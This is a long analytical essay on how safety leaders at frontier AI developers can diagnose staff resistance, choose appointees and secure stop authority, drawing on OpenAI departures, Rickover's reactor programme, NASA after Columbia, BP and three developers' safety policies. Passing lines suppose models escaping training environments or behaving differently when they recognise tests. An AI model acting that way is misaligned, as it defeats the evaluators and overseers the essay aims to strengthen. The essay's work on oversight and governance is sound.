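In Golden's terms this is exit and voice, but "entrenched resistance" implies dissent in the opposite direction. The people leaving are often those who would have welcomed a stricter safety leader, so their departures can make the leader's job harder. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 engineers want more caution. If ten of those 30 leave and only five of the other 70 do, the cautious share of the staff falls from 30% to about 24%, although nobody has changed their mind. And if Brehm and Gates are right about colleagues' influence, the engineers who remain will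 have fewer cautious people to copy.

### Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson's resignation is especially useful here because he tried to explain why well-meaning people were not being careful enough. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

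In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026), Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, not as opponents of safety. But he thought the company's sprints from one launch to the next kept it from being careful enough. He also blamed a mindset, writing that people who had succeeded through extreme confidence began with "unimpeded optimism" that they could solve problems as they arose, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

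OpenAI releases systems and repairs problems as they appear, a method it calls iterative deployment. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said he thought this had worked well for chatbots. But he objected that the method guarantees occasional failures, and that these grow as the systems become more capable. A chatbot's mistake is usually a bad answer, whereas an agent can do damage before anyone notices. He wanted redundancy like that at airports, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

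OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also cited its work on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. OpenAI had just shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests. This counts in the company's favour because it ran the tests before any public launch.

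The reply does not really answer Robinson's criticism, though. A company can pause after each failure, fix what went wrong and still be working by trial and error. Better evidence against him would be a record of OpenAI delaying work because a safeguard was unfinished, before anything had gone wrong. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is partly such evidence, but it is one decision, made soon after several incidents.

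Robinson also had a limited view of the engineering. He was not a programmer or data scientist, and his job was to explain the models and their risks to outsiders, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* pointed out. After twelve launches, he had a good idea of what happens as a release date approaches, but he was less well placed to know why an engineer chose one network configuration over another.

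"Entrenched" is an odd word for OpenAI's staff. Robinson said that after three and a half years he was among the longest-serving people at the company, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*. Heclo's temporary appointees led permanent staff. At OpenAI the safety leaders have come and gone quickly, as Gizmodo has joked, but so have many of the people they were supposed to influence. The launch schedule, the software and the way people get promoted may last from one year to the next, and newcomers take them as given.

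Some of the disagreement also comes from people above the safety leader. Sam Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. When employees objected to OpenAI's Pentagon contracts, he told them they did not get to weigh in on particular military strikes. That was a different issue, but staff who hear such an answer may become less willing to speak up about other things. A safety leader who meets no open objections should therefore not assume that everyone agrees.

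Many staff at frontier developers, including senior ones, say they want more caution, while their companies keep working in ways that make caution difficult. On this evidence, "entrenched resistance" is a poor description of these developers. But nearly all the evidence comes from people who signed a public letter or left their company. There doesn't seem to be a published survey of the engineers who build training environments, so a safety leader would have to find out what they think.

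### Five obstacles that look alike

Suppose engineers at a developer start 200 training runs in three months, 50 of them in the weeks just before a launch. They are required to complete a network check before each run. They skip it for 6 of the 150 runs in ordinary weeks (4%) and for 20 of the 50 runs before a launch (40%).

The dates suggest that something about launches led engineers to skip the 26 checks, since engineers who thought the check was useless would probably skip it in ordinary weeks too. A leader who saw only the total might conclude that the engineers didn't believe in the check. If most of the skipped checks had come from one team, disagreement or a senior colleague's bad example would be a more likely cause. If most had come from one type of environment, the checking software might not work on it.

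The table gives a sign that helps to identify each of five common obstacles, along with the remedy it calls for.

| Obstacle | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about risk | The same people skip the check in quiet weeks and can explain why | Evidence from the company's own systems, then a decision by someone with authority |
| Deadline pressure | People who support the check skip it just before a launch | More time or staff, or an earlier check |
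| Rewards for launches | Given extra time, people spend it on the product | Promotions and bonuses that give credit for safety work, including justified delays |
| Distrust of non-experts | Staff reject a request from the safety leader but accept it from a respected engineer | Engineers help to write the rule, and someone they respect technically explains it |
| Missing tools | Willing engineers with enough time cannot do the check, or get different answers | Build the tool or fund the research, and restrict the work until it exists |

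**Disagreement about risk** can be about the danger or about the remedy. An engineer may be very worried about losing control of AI and still think that requiring a second approval does nothing to prevent it. The leader should ask about each separately, preferably in private and before a meeting where people hear their manager's view. If the engineer doubts the danger, a demonstration may help. A tester could show a model escaping from an environment that the engineer built, which is harder to dismiss than a general warning. If the engineer doubts the remedy, the leader should consider that the engineer may be right. It helps if both agree beforehand what result would change their minds. If they still disagree, someone has to decide, because further meetings will only delay the work.

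**Deadline pressure** fits Robinson's account best, since he described people who meant well but were short of time. Another lecture about risk would do little for an engineer in this position, because they already agree with it. Moving the check earlier might help a good deal, because fewer people would be waiting for the result.

Some of the pressure comes from outside the company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. A safety leader can't fix this by persuading engineers. However, competition is a much better reason for refusing to pause for six months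 than for refusing a check that takes an hour, so a leader who knows how long each check takes can tell when people are using competition as an excuse.

**Rewards for launches** produce almost the same log as deadline pressure. To tell them apart, the leader could get one launch postponed by a week and watch what people do with the time. If they complete the checks, they were short of time. If they spend the week raising the model's scores, they probably expect more credit for scores than for checks. One postponement would not settle it, since the runs before a launch may also be larger and harder to check, so promotion records would help. If the engineers who rose fastest launched the most, and nobody rose after holding something back, junior staff will have noticed that launches lead to promotion.

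Leike's complaint about shiny products suggests that rewards matter as much as deadlines, but he was describing the company's priorities and did not show how OpenAI paid or promoted individual engineers. Safety leaders also usually cannot change how engineers are rewarded, because other managers decide on promotions, so they will need the chief executive's help.

**Distrust of non-experts** is easy to mistake for disagreement about risk, because a sceptical engineer will usually criticise the rule and not the person who wrote it. A simple test is to have a respected engineer make the same request to a similar team. If that team accepts it, the evidence for the rule was probably good enough already.

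In later research on public agencies, Brehm and Gates found that employees who felt well trained and supported were more likely to trust their supervisors than those who reported constant monitoring and a strict hierarchy. Managers who stood up for their staff against outsiders were particularly good at earning trust. Employees who trusted their supervisors said they worked harder and broke fewer rules, and the supervisors had more influence over how they spent their time. These were employees' own reports, and good employees may get along better with their bosses. Even so, a safety leader who defends an engineer from unfair blame may hear about the next problem sooner.

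Distrust can also keep useful knowledge out of a company. Robinson said that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft safe, running reactors or protecting the financial system, and he wanted AI companies to rely more on people from such fields. This doesn't prove that engineers rejected outside experts, since the company may not have tried to hire any. Engineers are also sometimes right to be wary. A reactor can run for decades on much the same design, while a training environment may be out of date in a month, so an expert from the nuclear industry would need the engineers' help to turn sound principles into workable checks.

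**Missing tools** are the obstacle that orders and persuasion can do least to remove. Some are ordinary software that nobody has had time to write, such as a program that lists every route from a training environment to the internet. Others depend on research. Robinson wanted new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world lacked the means to slow development deliberately. Engineers ordered to prove that a model will behave safely unobserved may produce a document, but it won't be proof. A leader could more honestly order them to limit what the model can reach until a reliable test exists.

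One obstacle can cause another. A check that takes a day because the tool is bad will conflict with every deadline, and an engineer who has skipped it many times without trouble may decide it was never necessary. It therefore makes sense for a leader to provide a working tool and enough time before trying to change anyone's mind. Some engineers will then start doing the check without being persuaded. The leader can focus on those who still skip it, whose reasons should be easier to find.

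## Choosing the person: outsider or insider, loyalist or expert

An engineer who has been skipping a network check will tell some people why and not others, so the choice of safety leader partly determines how much that leader will hear. Suppose a chief executive has three candidates: a deputy who has worked with her for years and shares her aims, a research engineer whom the training teams already go to for advice, and a former nuclear plant manager who spent thirty years preventing accidents but has never trained a model.

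Few people have all three advantages. The value of the deputy's loyalty also depends on what the chief executive wants. If she is willing to delay a launch until the safety work is finished, a loyal deputy will delay it with her support. But if she mainly wants launches on time, his loyalty could make the company less safe.

### What presidents give up for loyalty

American presidents make this choice for about 4,000 political appointees, while other developed democracies have between a few dozen and a few hundred, according to Lewis's (2024) review of the research. Almost all scholars agree that large numbers of appointees move an agency's policies towards what the president wants. But the programmes and agencies that appointees run tend to perform worse.

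Part of the reason is how presidents find people. *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (Lewis, 2009) explains that the White House runs two searches side by side, one for people who can do a particular job and one for places to put supporters who want jobs. Many of these supporters are young and have mostly worked for the party or its allies. A company could make the same mistake by giving the safety post to a trusted executive who needs a new role.

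Loyalty can even leave a president with less control. Suppose a loyal official tries to carry out 90% of what the president wants but succeeds at only 50% of what he tries. An expert with her own opinions tries to carry out 60% and succeeds at 90% of it. The president gets 45% of what he wants from the loyalist and 54% from the expert. These numbers are invented, but Lewis thought something similar had happened at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It had two to three times as many appointees as other agencies of its size, and they made it less competent and eventually harder for the president to control.

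Presidents choose appointees more carefully for technical agencies, where a bad appointment can cause an obvious failure. Lewis noted in the 2024 review that presidents tend to put people they owe a favour in agencies whose results are hard to observe. This is worrying for AI safety, where serious accidents are too rare to expose a weak leader quickly.

In the 2007 study of federal programmes, Lewis found that programmes run by appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower out of 100 than similar programmes run by career managers. This gives an idea of how much competence presidents lose by using appointees. The gap is modest, about enough to move a programme from the 10th percentile to the 5th. Of the career managers, 71% had worked in their bureau before they ran it, compared with 25% of the Senate-confirmed appointees. The career managers had also been in the job for 38 months on average, and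 the Senate-confirmed appointees for 20.

Programmes whose chief served a fixed term scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, twice the gap between appointees and career managers. Only about 7% of the programmes had such a chief, and those programmes may have been unusual in other ways. Even so, anyone who has found a good safety leader to appoint should probably consider how long that person will be able to stay.

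Always hiring from outside has a drawback too, because civil servants who know that the top jobs will go to appointees have less reason to become experts and more reason to leave. The same could happen among a developer's testers if they see every head of safety arrive from another company.

### Loyal directors with independent staff

An appointer might get some of both qualities by choosing a loyal leader and an expert team. *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (Krause, Lewis and Douglas, 2006) tested a version of this idea on the people who forecast tax revenue for American states. Forecasts are a convenient test of competence because they can later be compared with actual revenue. If a state forecasts $9.4 billion and collects $10 billion, its error is 6%.

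The researchers expected loyalists and experts to make opposite mistakes. A governor's allies like high revenue forecasts, which leave room for tax cuts or new spending. Career forecasters prefer low ones because they will be blamed if the state runs out of money. If the two groups have to work together, each might correct the other.

Krause and colleagues used forecasts from all 50 states between 1987 and 2002, and the average error was about 7%. The table shows the errors that one of their main models implies for four ways of choosing the budget director and staff. The researchers calculated the figures for merit-selected staff themselves, and the others follow from their coefficients.

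| Staff | Governor alone chooses the director | Department head chooses the director |
|---|---|---|
| Selected on merit | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Hired and fired at will | 10.4% | 6.5% |

Both mixed arrangements did better than the unmixed ones, but the evidence is strong for only part of this pattern. When the governor chose the director, merit-selected staff cut the error by about 4.5 percentage points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Among states with merit-selected staff, the governor's directors did not clearly do better than the department heads' directors. Department heads chose the director in only 6% of the cases, and one of the main comparisons was no longer statistically significant without Texas.

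The firmest result is therefore that merit selection of staff was associated with errors about 4 points lower on average. The way a state chose its director made no detectable difference by itself. But states with unpredictable revenue might have chosen different systems from the start. Krause and colleagues found little sign that forecasting had been unusually difficult before the nine cases in which a state changed its system, but nine cases are too few to rule this out.

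This suggests that a chief executive's loyal deputy could do the job reasonably well at a frontier developer if the people who test the models are good and feel free to report bad results. Developers do hire engineers for their skill, but American companies can usually dismiss staff much more easily than a state can dismiss civil servants. A tester who expects to be fired for an unwelcome result may start to make the same optimistic mistakes as the deputy. Her warning is also harder to confirm than a revenue forecast, which can be checked against actual revenue a year later, because a dangerous model may do no harm before it is replaced.

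### Leaders who have done the work

Hospitals offer some evidence on whether professionals work better under a leader from their own profession. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) examined whether doctors ran the 100 American hospitals that scored highest in each of cancer, digestive disorders and heart care in a 2009 *US News & World Report* ranking. Doctors ran 235 of the country's 6,500 hospitals. Among the 100 cancer hospitals, they ran 33 of the top 50 and 18 of the bottom 50.

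In each of the three specialties, the hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher out of 100 than the others, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The pattern also held when Goodall used the hospitals' ranks instead of their scores, so a few outstanding hospitals do not account for it. She suggested that doctors understand a hospital's core work intuitively and have more credibility with its medical staff, which may help them recruit good people.

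However, this is a correlation at a single point in time, and Goodall was clear that it doesn't prove doctors are better leaders. The best hospitals may simply prefer to hire doctors, or doctors may prefer to work at the best hospitals. About a third of the score came from a survey of doctors, who may rate a hospital more highly if another doctor runs it. A more convincing study would follow the same hospitals before and after a change of leader.

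The reform in Chile comes closer to that. Deaths fell there when younger people with management training replaced older doctors without any. The two results can both be right, because a doctor can have the surgeons' respect and still run a hospital badly. A widely admired AI researcher may be just as unprepared for a job that consists largely of arguing about schedules and permissions. If the engineers would take either of two candidates seriously, the better choice is probably the one who has already managed people through that kind of disagreement.

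### Hyman Rickover and the Navy's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1949 to 1982, is the best-known example of a technical leader who made a dangerous technology reliable. The Navy says its reactors have never had an accident. Rickover was an insider and an expert, but few people in the Navy would have called him a loyalist.

Rickover trained as an electrical engineer and led the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships during the Second World War. In 1946 the Navy sent him and a few other officers to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the wartime atomic sites, to learn about reactors. He was 46, and nobody had yet used a reactor to power a ship.

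The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, controlled reactor development, while the Navy controlled its ships. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) describes how Rickover headed the naval reactor office in both organisations from 1949. When he needed the commission's approval for something as a naval officer, he could in effect approve his own request. Reactor builders such as Westinghouse and General Electric could not play one agency off against the other. *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, went to sea in January 1955, about six years after he took on both jobs.

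Rickover chose his people himself, and his interviews with officers who wanted to join the programme were often harsh. Jimmy Carter, the future president, recalled telling him that he had not always done his best at the Naval Academy. Rickover asked "Why not?" and ended the interview, but he accepted Carter. Recruits studied reactor theory in a classroom and learned to operate a real reactor on land before they went to sea. After a couple of decades, most of the people who ran the Navy's reactors had passed his interview and taken his courses.

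He also put representatives at the contractors' laboratories and at the shipyards. They reported directly to him, not to the contractor or the local naval commander, and he expected to hear about problems before the contractor had tidied them up. His headquarters staff had to send him copies of their letters, including drafts, so that he could see what they were telling people. A safety leader could do something similar by placing an engineer in each training team and deciding that engineer's pay and promotion. Without that control, the engineer would soon have good reasons to side with the team.

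Much of this would have been impossible in another setting. The government was the only customer for naval reactors, so a contractor who disliked Rickover's standards could not sell the same reactor to someone less demanding. The technology also changed slowly. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in its second nuclear submarine, had trouble with it, and went back to the pressurised-water design it has used ever since. A lesson an officer learned in 1960 was still useful in 1980. Rickover also had more than thirty years to train people. The Navy twice passed him over for promotion to admiral, which would have forced him to retire, but his supporters in Congress pressured it into promoting him in 1953.

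But the setting can't explain everything, because other programmes had similar advantages and worse results. The Soviet naval programme also had one customer and used pressurised-water reactors. Its submarine K-19 lost reactor coolant in 1961, exposing crew members to fatal doses of radiation, and a reactor on another submarine exploded during refuelling in 1985. The US Army had a small reactor programme under the same Atomic Energy Commission, and an accident at one of its reactors in Idaho killed three operators in 1961. These programmes differed from Rickover's in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate his contribution, but it makes it hard to believe that any competent officer in his position would have had the same record. His methods also outlasted him, partly because a legal order preserved his office.

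Rickover's record also has limits. The nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry thought a pipe had probably failed and let in seawater, after which the submarine lost reactor power. The reactor did not release dangerous radiation, but its shutdown may have left the crew unable to drive the submarine to the surface. A safety leader who concentrates on one hazard can likewise miss how a safeguard against it affects the rest of the system.

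His critics had other complaints. He humiliated people, and he is said to have shortened the front legs of the interview chair so that candidates kept sliding off. His influence over officers' careers made it risky to disagree with him. Some naval officers thought that he turned submarine captains into reactor engineers at the expense of tactics, and that he was too slow to consider other designs. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts worth more than $60,000 from General Dynamics, a contractor whose work he had overseen, which shows why a leader with that much control also needs oversight.

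Harshness would probably work even less well at a frontier developer, because AI engineers can work elsewhere, while naval officers who wanted to work on submarine reactors had to put up with Rickover. People who expect to be shouted at also tend to report problems late. The parts of his method that seem worth copying, the training and the separate line of reports, don't require a frightening boss.

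Unlike a safety officer, Rickover was responsible for delivering working reactors on time as well as for their safety, so when he delayed a submarine he was delaying his own project. Contractors had to take his objections seriously because he also decided whether their work was good enough to buy. A head of preparedness who recommends safeguards for someone else's model has a very different job, even with Rickover's knowledge and determination.

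### The people OpenAI chose

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, its head of preparedness, from elsewhere in the AI industry. Mint reported that he was on Anthropic's technical staff from May 2025 to February 2026. Before that, he was a product manager at Google DeepMind for almost three years and worked on artificially generated training data for its Gemini models. He has also worked at Palantir, Unity Technologies and Everyday Robots. He therefore knows how product teams think, which should help him judge whether their deadlines are real.

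Sam Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" he had met for the role and said that he would sleep better that night. Scandinaro has warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI. The chief executive's support is valuable to someone who has to ask other managers for changes, but it is not evidence that the engineers respect him. He also had to learn how OpenAI works while releases continued, and Lewis's results suggest that experience inside an organisation matters more than a varied career.

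OpenAI had already tried a technical expert from outside. Aleksander Madry, its first head of preparedness, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he led a centre on deployable machine learning. The company later moved him to work on AI reasoning, and other researchers in the preparedness group left soon afterwards. A safety leader with strong technical skills can also help make models more capable, so a company can be tempted to reassign them. Whoever appoints an expert may need to promise to leave them in the job.

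Mia Glaese was head of alignment before she took on her current role, according to PYMNTS, so she already knew the staff and the systems. Of the four people here, her position is most like Rickover's, because she answers for both research and safety. But unlike Rickover, she works in a market with several competitors, on a technology that changes every few months. Her arrangement also may not last. Stan reported that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Engineers who have watched the company reorganise twice may reasonably wait to see whether a new instruction lasts before they change their habits.

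Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, is also an insider who led safety teams at OpenAI before her appointment. In July 2026 the company was still looking for a permanent successor to Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and held the post since 2024. It is not clear whether the company has since filled the post. The delay could matter, because federal agencies whose top posts are often vacant report less long-term planning and lower morale, according to Lewis. An acting head is better than a vacancy, but engineers who dislike one of Jain's rules might wait for her successor. Making her permanent would also show other safety staff that they can reach the top job.

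Paul Christiano has perhaps the strongest technical reputation of the four. Axios reported that he contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide its training. After leaving OpenAI in 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and was a senior adviser at the federal government's AI testing body. He has therefore spent time away from the company's deadlines. As a director he depends largely on what management tells him, so his expertise will probably be most useful for asking questions a less technical director would not think of and for noticing incomplete answers.

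OpenAI seems to have chosen technical people from the AI industry for all four positions. That gives them a fair chance of getting engineers to listen, but it also means they have learned much of what they know about safety from companies with the same habits. None of the careers these outlets describe includes work in an industry with a longer safety record.

### Experts from nuclear power and aviation

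David Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on people like former nuclear plant managers. Such a manager would bring experience that is hard to get at a young company. She has seen how a shortcut becomes normal after it works a hundred times, and she knows that two safeguards are not independent if the same fault can disable both. She would also have less to lose than an AI researcher if a delay made her unpopular in the AI industry.

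The objection is that engineers won't listen to her. Suppose she asks for each model to pass a fixed set of tests before training continues. An engineer replies that the model may recognise the tests and behave differently during them, which a reactor cannot do. If she has no answer, the engineers may ignore her even when she is right about something else. Goodall's work gives this worry some support, but it shows only a correlation among hospitals.

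But she can find out whether a model's network controls work without understanding how the model learns. She can ask what happens if the server that blocks internet access crashes, who would notice, and when somebody last tested this. If the engineers have never tested it, they can't dismiss her question by saying she has never trained a model. She would need much more help to judge whether testers had spent long enough looking for a dangerous capability, because that depends on how models behave and how people get the most out of them.

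Rickover's career also suggests that a person can acquire technical standing. He had no experience with reactors when he arrived at Oak Ridge, and he studied them for months before he directed anyone's work. He had the advantage of starting when almost everyone else was also new to the subject. An outsider who joins a frontier developer today has more to catch up on, but the engineers also have to relearn parts of their work whenever the methods change.

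The safest way to use such a person may be to make her deputy to a respected AI engineer, responsible for areas such as containment, permissions and investigating near misses. She could spend her first few months working alongside the teams and reading their old incident reports. The engineer could correct her when a rule from the nuclear industry doesn't fit, and she could object when he accepts a risk merely because everyone at the company is used to it. The arrangement would fail if he could overrule her in private. She would need her own access to the chief executive or the board, and the engineers would need to know that she had it.

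## Securing authority over training and release

A safety leader usually has the most bargaining power before accepting the job, while the company is still trying to hire them. After that, any additional authority has to come from a manager who would be giving it up. Candidates should therefore find out exactly what authority they will have over training and release, and get the important parts in writing.

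### Powers to settle before taking the post

Stop authority is the power to halt a training run or a release without first persuading the person who wants it to go ahead. Without it, work continues during a dispute, so whoever wants to continue can get their way by delaying the decision. The agreement should cover training as well as release. A leader who could block only releases would have had no power over the research model that got limited internet access in September 2026, because OpenAI was still training it.

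A developer can give teams, rather than one senior person, the authority to stop a training run. At OpenAI, monitoring software passes likely violations of critical security boundaries to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). They don't have to find and persuade an executive first. But a busy team can still ignore this expectation, which it couldn't do if the software paused the run automatically.

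A safety leader's reporting line matters because a boss can drop an objection before anyone else hears it. Suppose the head of safety reports to the executive in charge of launches. She tells him that a model needs two more weeks of testing, he thinks she is exaggerating, and the chief executive never finds out. If she reports to the chief executive instead, the person responsible for the whole company hears her objection and decides whether to overrule it.

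She also needs her own budget and technical staff, or she will have to accept the launch team's analysis of its own model. Computing time is a large part of that need. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and if that comes out of a research department's budget, the department will be tempted to ask for less monitoring whenever it runs short. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety and security committee, said about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of a 2026 trial. Even with a staff that large, a safety leader would also want to know who can move those people to other work.

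Access to the board means that the safety leader can speak to directors without the chief executive present. Otherwise, directors get management's version of what the safety staff think. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told OpenAI's board that a joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. At the 2026 trial, Toner and others described raising concerns about the company's safety processes, according to Courthouse News. A regular private meeting with the safety leader would let directors check a claim like Altman's the same week.

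A safety leader also needs a say in promotions, which is easier to overlook. An engineer who stops a run at the leader's request, and then misses a promotion because the model was late, probably won't stop another run. The leader should at least contribute to the performance reviews of people who approve training environments or decide when testing is finished, but doesn't need to control every engineer's career.

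Finally, a chief executive who can dismiss the safety leader at any time has some control over all the leader's other powers. Under the European Union's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, a bank needs the prior approval of its supervisory directors to remove its head of risk management, who can also take concerns straight to them. A frontier developer could adopt this rule voluntarily. Lewis's results for federal programmes suggest that a fixed term would also help.

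### What NASA changed after Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers tried to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, found that NASA's safety organisation depended for much of its money on the shuttle programme it was supposed to check. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but contributed little. They had few analysts of their own, so in any disagreement the programme's engineers nearly always had more information. Managers in effect asked the engineers who wanted photographs of the wing to prove first that it was damaged.

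The programme could also waive its own technical requirements. The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. The original design did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam strikes happened so often that people came to treat them as a maintenance problem. When a large piece came off during a launch in October 2002, managers did not classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required more urgent attention.

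The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority, funded by NASA headquarters and not responsible for the shuttle's cost or schedule. The authority would set the technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. A safety leader at a frontier developer should probably ask for control over exceptions as well. Otherwise, a research manager could exempt an urgent training run from the network check, and the leader would have no authority to stop it.

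NASA had already tried a weaker remedy. After the Challenger accident in 1986, it set up a safety office at headquarters, but the office did not control the money or staff for safety work at the centres that ran the shuttle. In 2003, the board that investigated the Columbia accident found much the same weakness.

NASA first tried to follow the board's advice by making its chief engineer the technical authority and having him delegate decisions to named experts in each field. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, replaced this with a system that ran through the agency's centres and covered engineering, safety and crew health. Programme managers kept control of cost and schedule. The technical authorities had a separate chain of command and did not depend on the programmes for funding. Disputes between the two sides moved up both chains, as far as the administrator if necessary.

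In June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching Discovery because foam could still come off part of its tank. Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and Discovery came home safely. The new authority could not stop an administrator who was determined to launch. But the objection reached him before launch, with the reasons on record, whereas in 2003 the engineers' worries had stopped several levels below the administrator.

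The objectors had more success in 2009. A piece of a hydrogen valve had broken off during the previous flight, and engineers could not agree that the next launch would be safe. After a review that lasted nearly 14 hours, NASA postponed the launch from February to March. NASA later published this as a case study for its own staff, and it may not be typical, because agencies naturally prefer to teach from their successes.

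The shuttle flew 22 more times after the Columbia accident without losing a crew, but we can learn little about the new system from that record. Two of the first 113 flights had killed their crews. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 67%. The meetings in 2006 and 2009 are better evidence because they show what people did when someone objected.

### BP's safety staff inside its operating units

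BP also made decisions that nobody independent had checked. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting an enormous oil spill. A presidential commission found that BP lacked adequate controls to ensure that its main decisions about the well were sound engineering. Several of those decisions had saved time or money but increased the risk.

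Bob Dudley announced a new Safety and Operational Risk function that September, just before he became chief executive. He put Mark Bly, who had led the company's own investigation, in charge of it, and Bly reported directly to him. The function set common standards, audited compliance with them, and had the authority to intervene in any of BP's technical activities. It also placed specialists inside refineries, drilling projects and other operations.

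Such a specialist might work beside a refinery manager every day but report to Bly's organisation. If the manager wanted to postpone repairing a pressure valve, the specialist could object immediately and take the matter to senior safety staff if the manager went ahead. The manager remained responsible for running the plant safely, which should have reduced the risk of the carelessness that Pernell suspected at banks with chief risk officers.

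Dudley also based performance bonuses in BP's operating businesses solely on safety, compliance and reducing operational risk for the last three months of 2010. A frontier developer could do the same for the quarter after a serious incident, although engineers would soon notice if it then restored the old bonuses.

BP's reports give some evidence of improvement. The company counted 74 of the most serious leaks and other losses of containment in 2010, 74 in 2011, 43 in 2012 and 20 in 2013. In the same period it sold about half of its oil and gas installations and two large American refineries, which left fewer places where an accident could happen. If the sales alone had halved the count, it would have been about 37 in 2013 rather than 20. This comparison is rough, because BP may have sold the sites that leaked most.

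American regulators also tightened their rules after the spill, and the shock must have made many people more careful. The counts are therefore consistent with the safety function helping, but they don't measure how much it contributed. Even after the improvement, a fire in 2022 killed two workers at an Ohio refinery that BP operated.

### The written powers at three developers

Among employees with safety posts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer seems to have the strongest written powers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts and checks whether the policy has enough resources. The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of Anthropic's models. The officer and the chief executive together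 decide whether each assessment is adequate and what development or deployment should follow.

They then have to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Usually this is only a notification, but the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models. An outside check makes sense here because a company can easily persuade itself that its rivals would do the same anyway.

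The policy requires approval from both the chief executive and the officer, but it has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them and does not protect the officer from dismissal. A chief executive who wanted to proceed despite the officer's veto might be able to appoint a more agreeable officer. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who would be much harder to remove than an ordinary employee. However, his research duties also gave him reasons to want new models.

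Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient other than the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. In March 2026 the company published a new version of its reporting procedure, which also lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations (Anthropic, 2026). These rules let engineers report concerns without going through an officer who isn't doing the job. However, the policy the officer enforces no longer includes Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

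OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power, since it only makes recommendations under the April 2025 framework. In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review between stages of development, but staff don't have to take their decisions to the group. If the people who want to continue can choose whether to consult it, they may be least likely to do so when they expect it to object. The group has also lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired it in 2025. She left in July 2026, one of several safety departures reported in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

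The board's Safety and Security Committee has the stronger power, since it can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI can't quietly remove this power, because it rests partly on commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. But Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever halted a release, so outsiders can't tell how willing it is to do so.

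Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three bodies that might review the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google compliance council. If a model reached that level, the company could release it only after the appropriate body judged the safety case adequate. The September 2025 version extended safety case reviews to some large internal deployments. A council is harder to dismiss than one officer, but each member can assume that someone else has read the safety case carefully.

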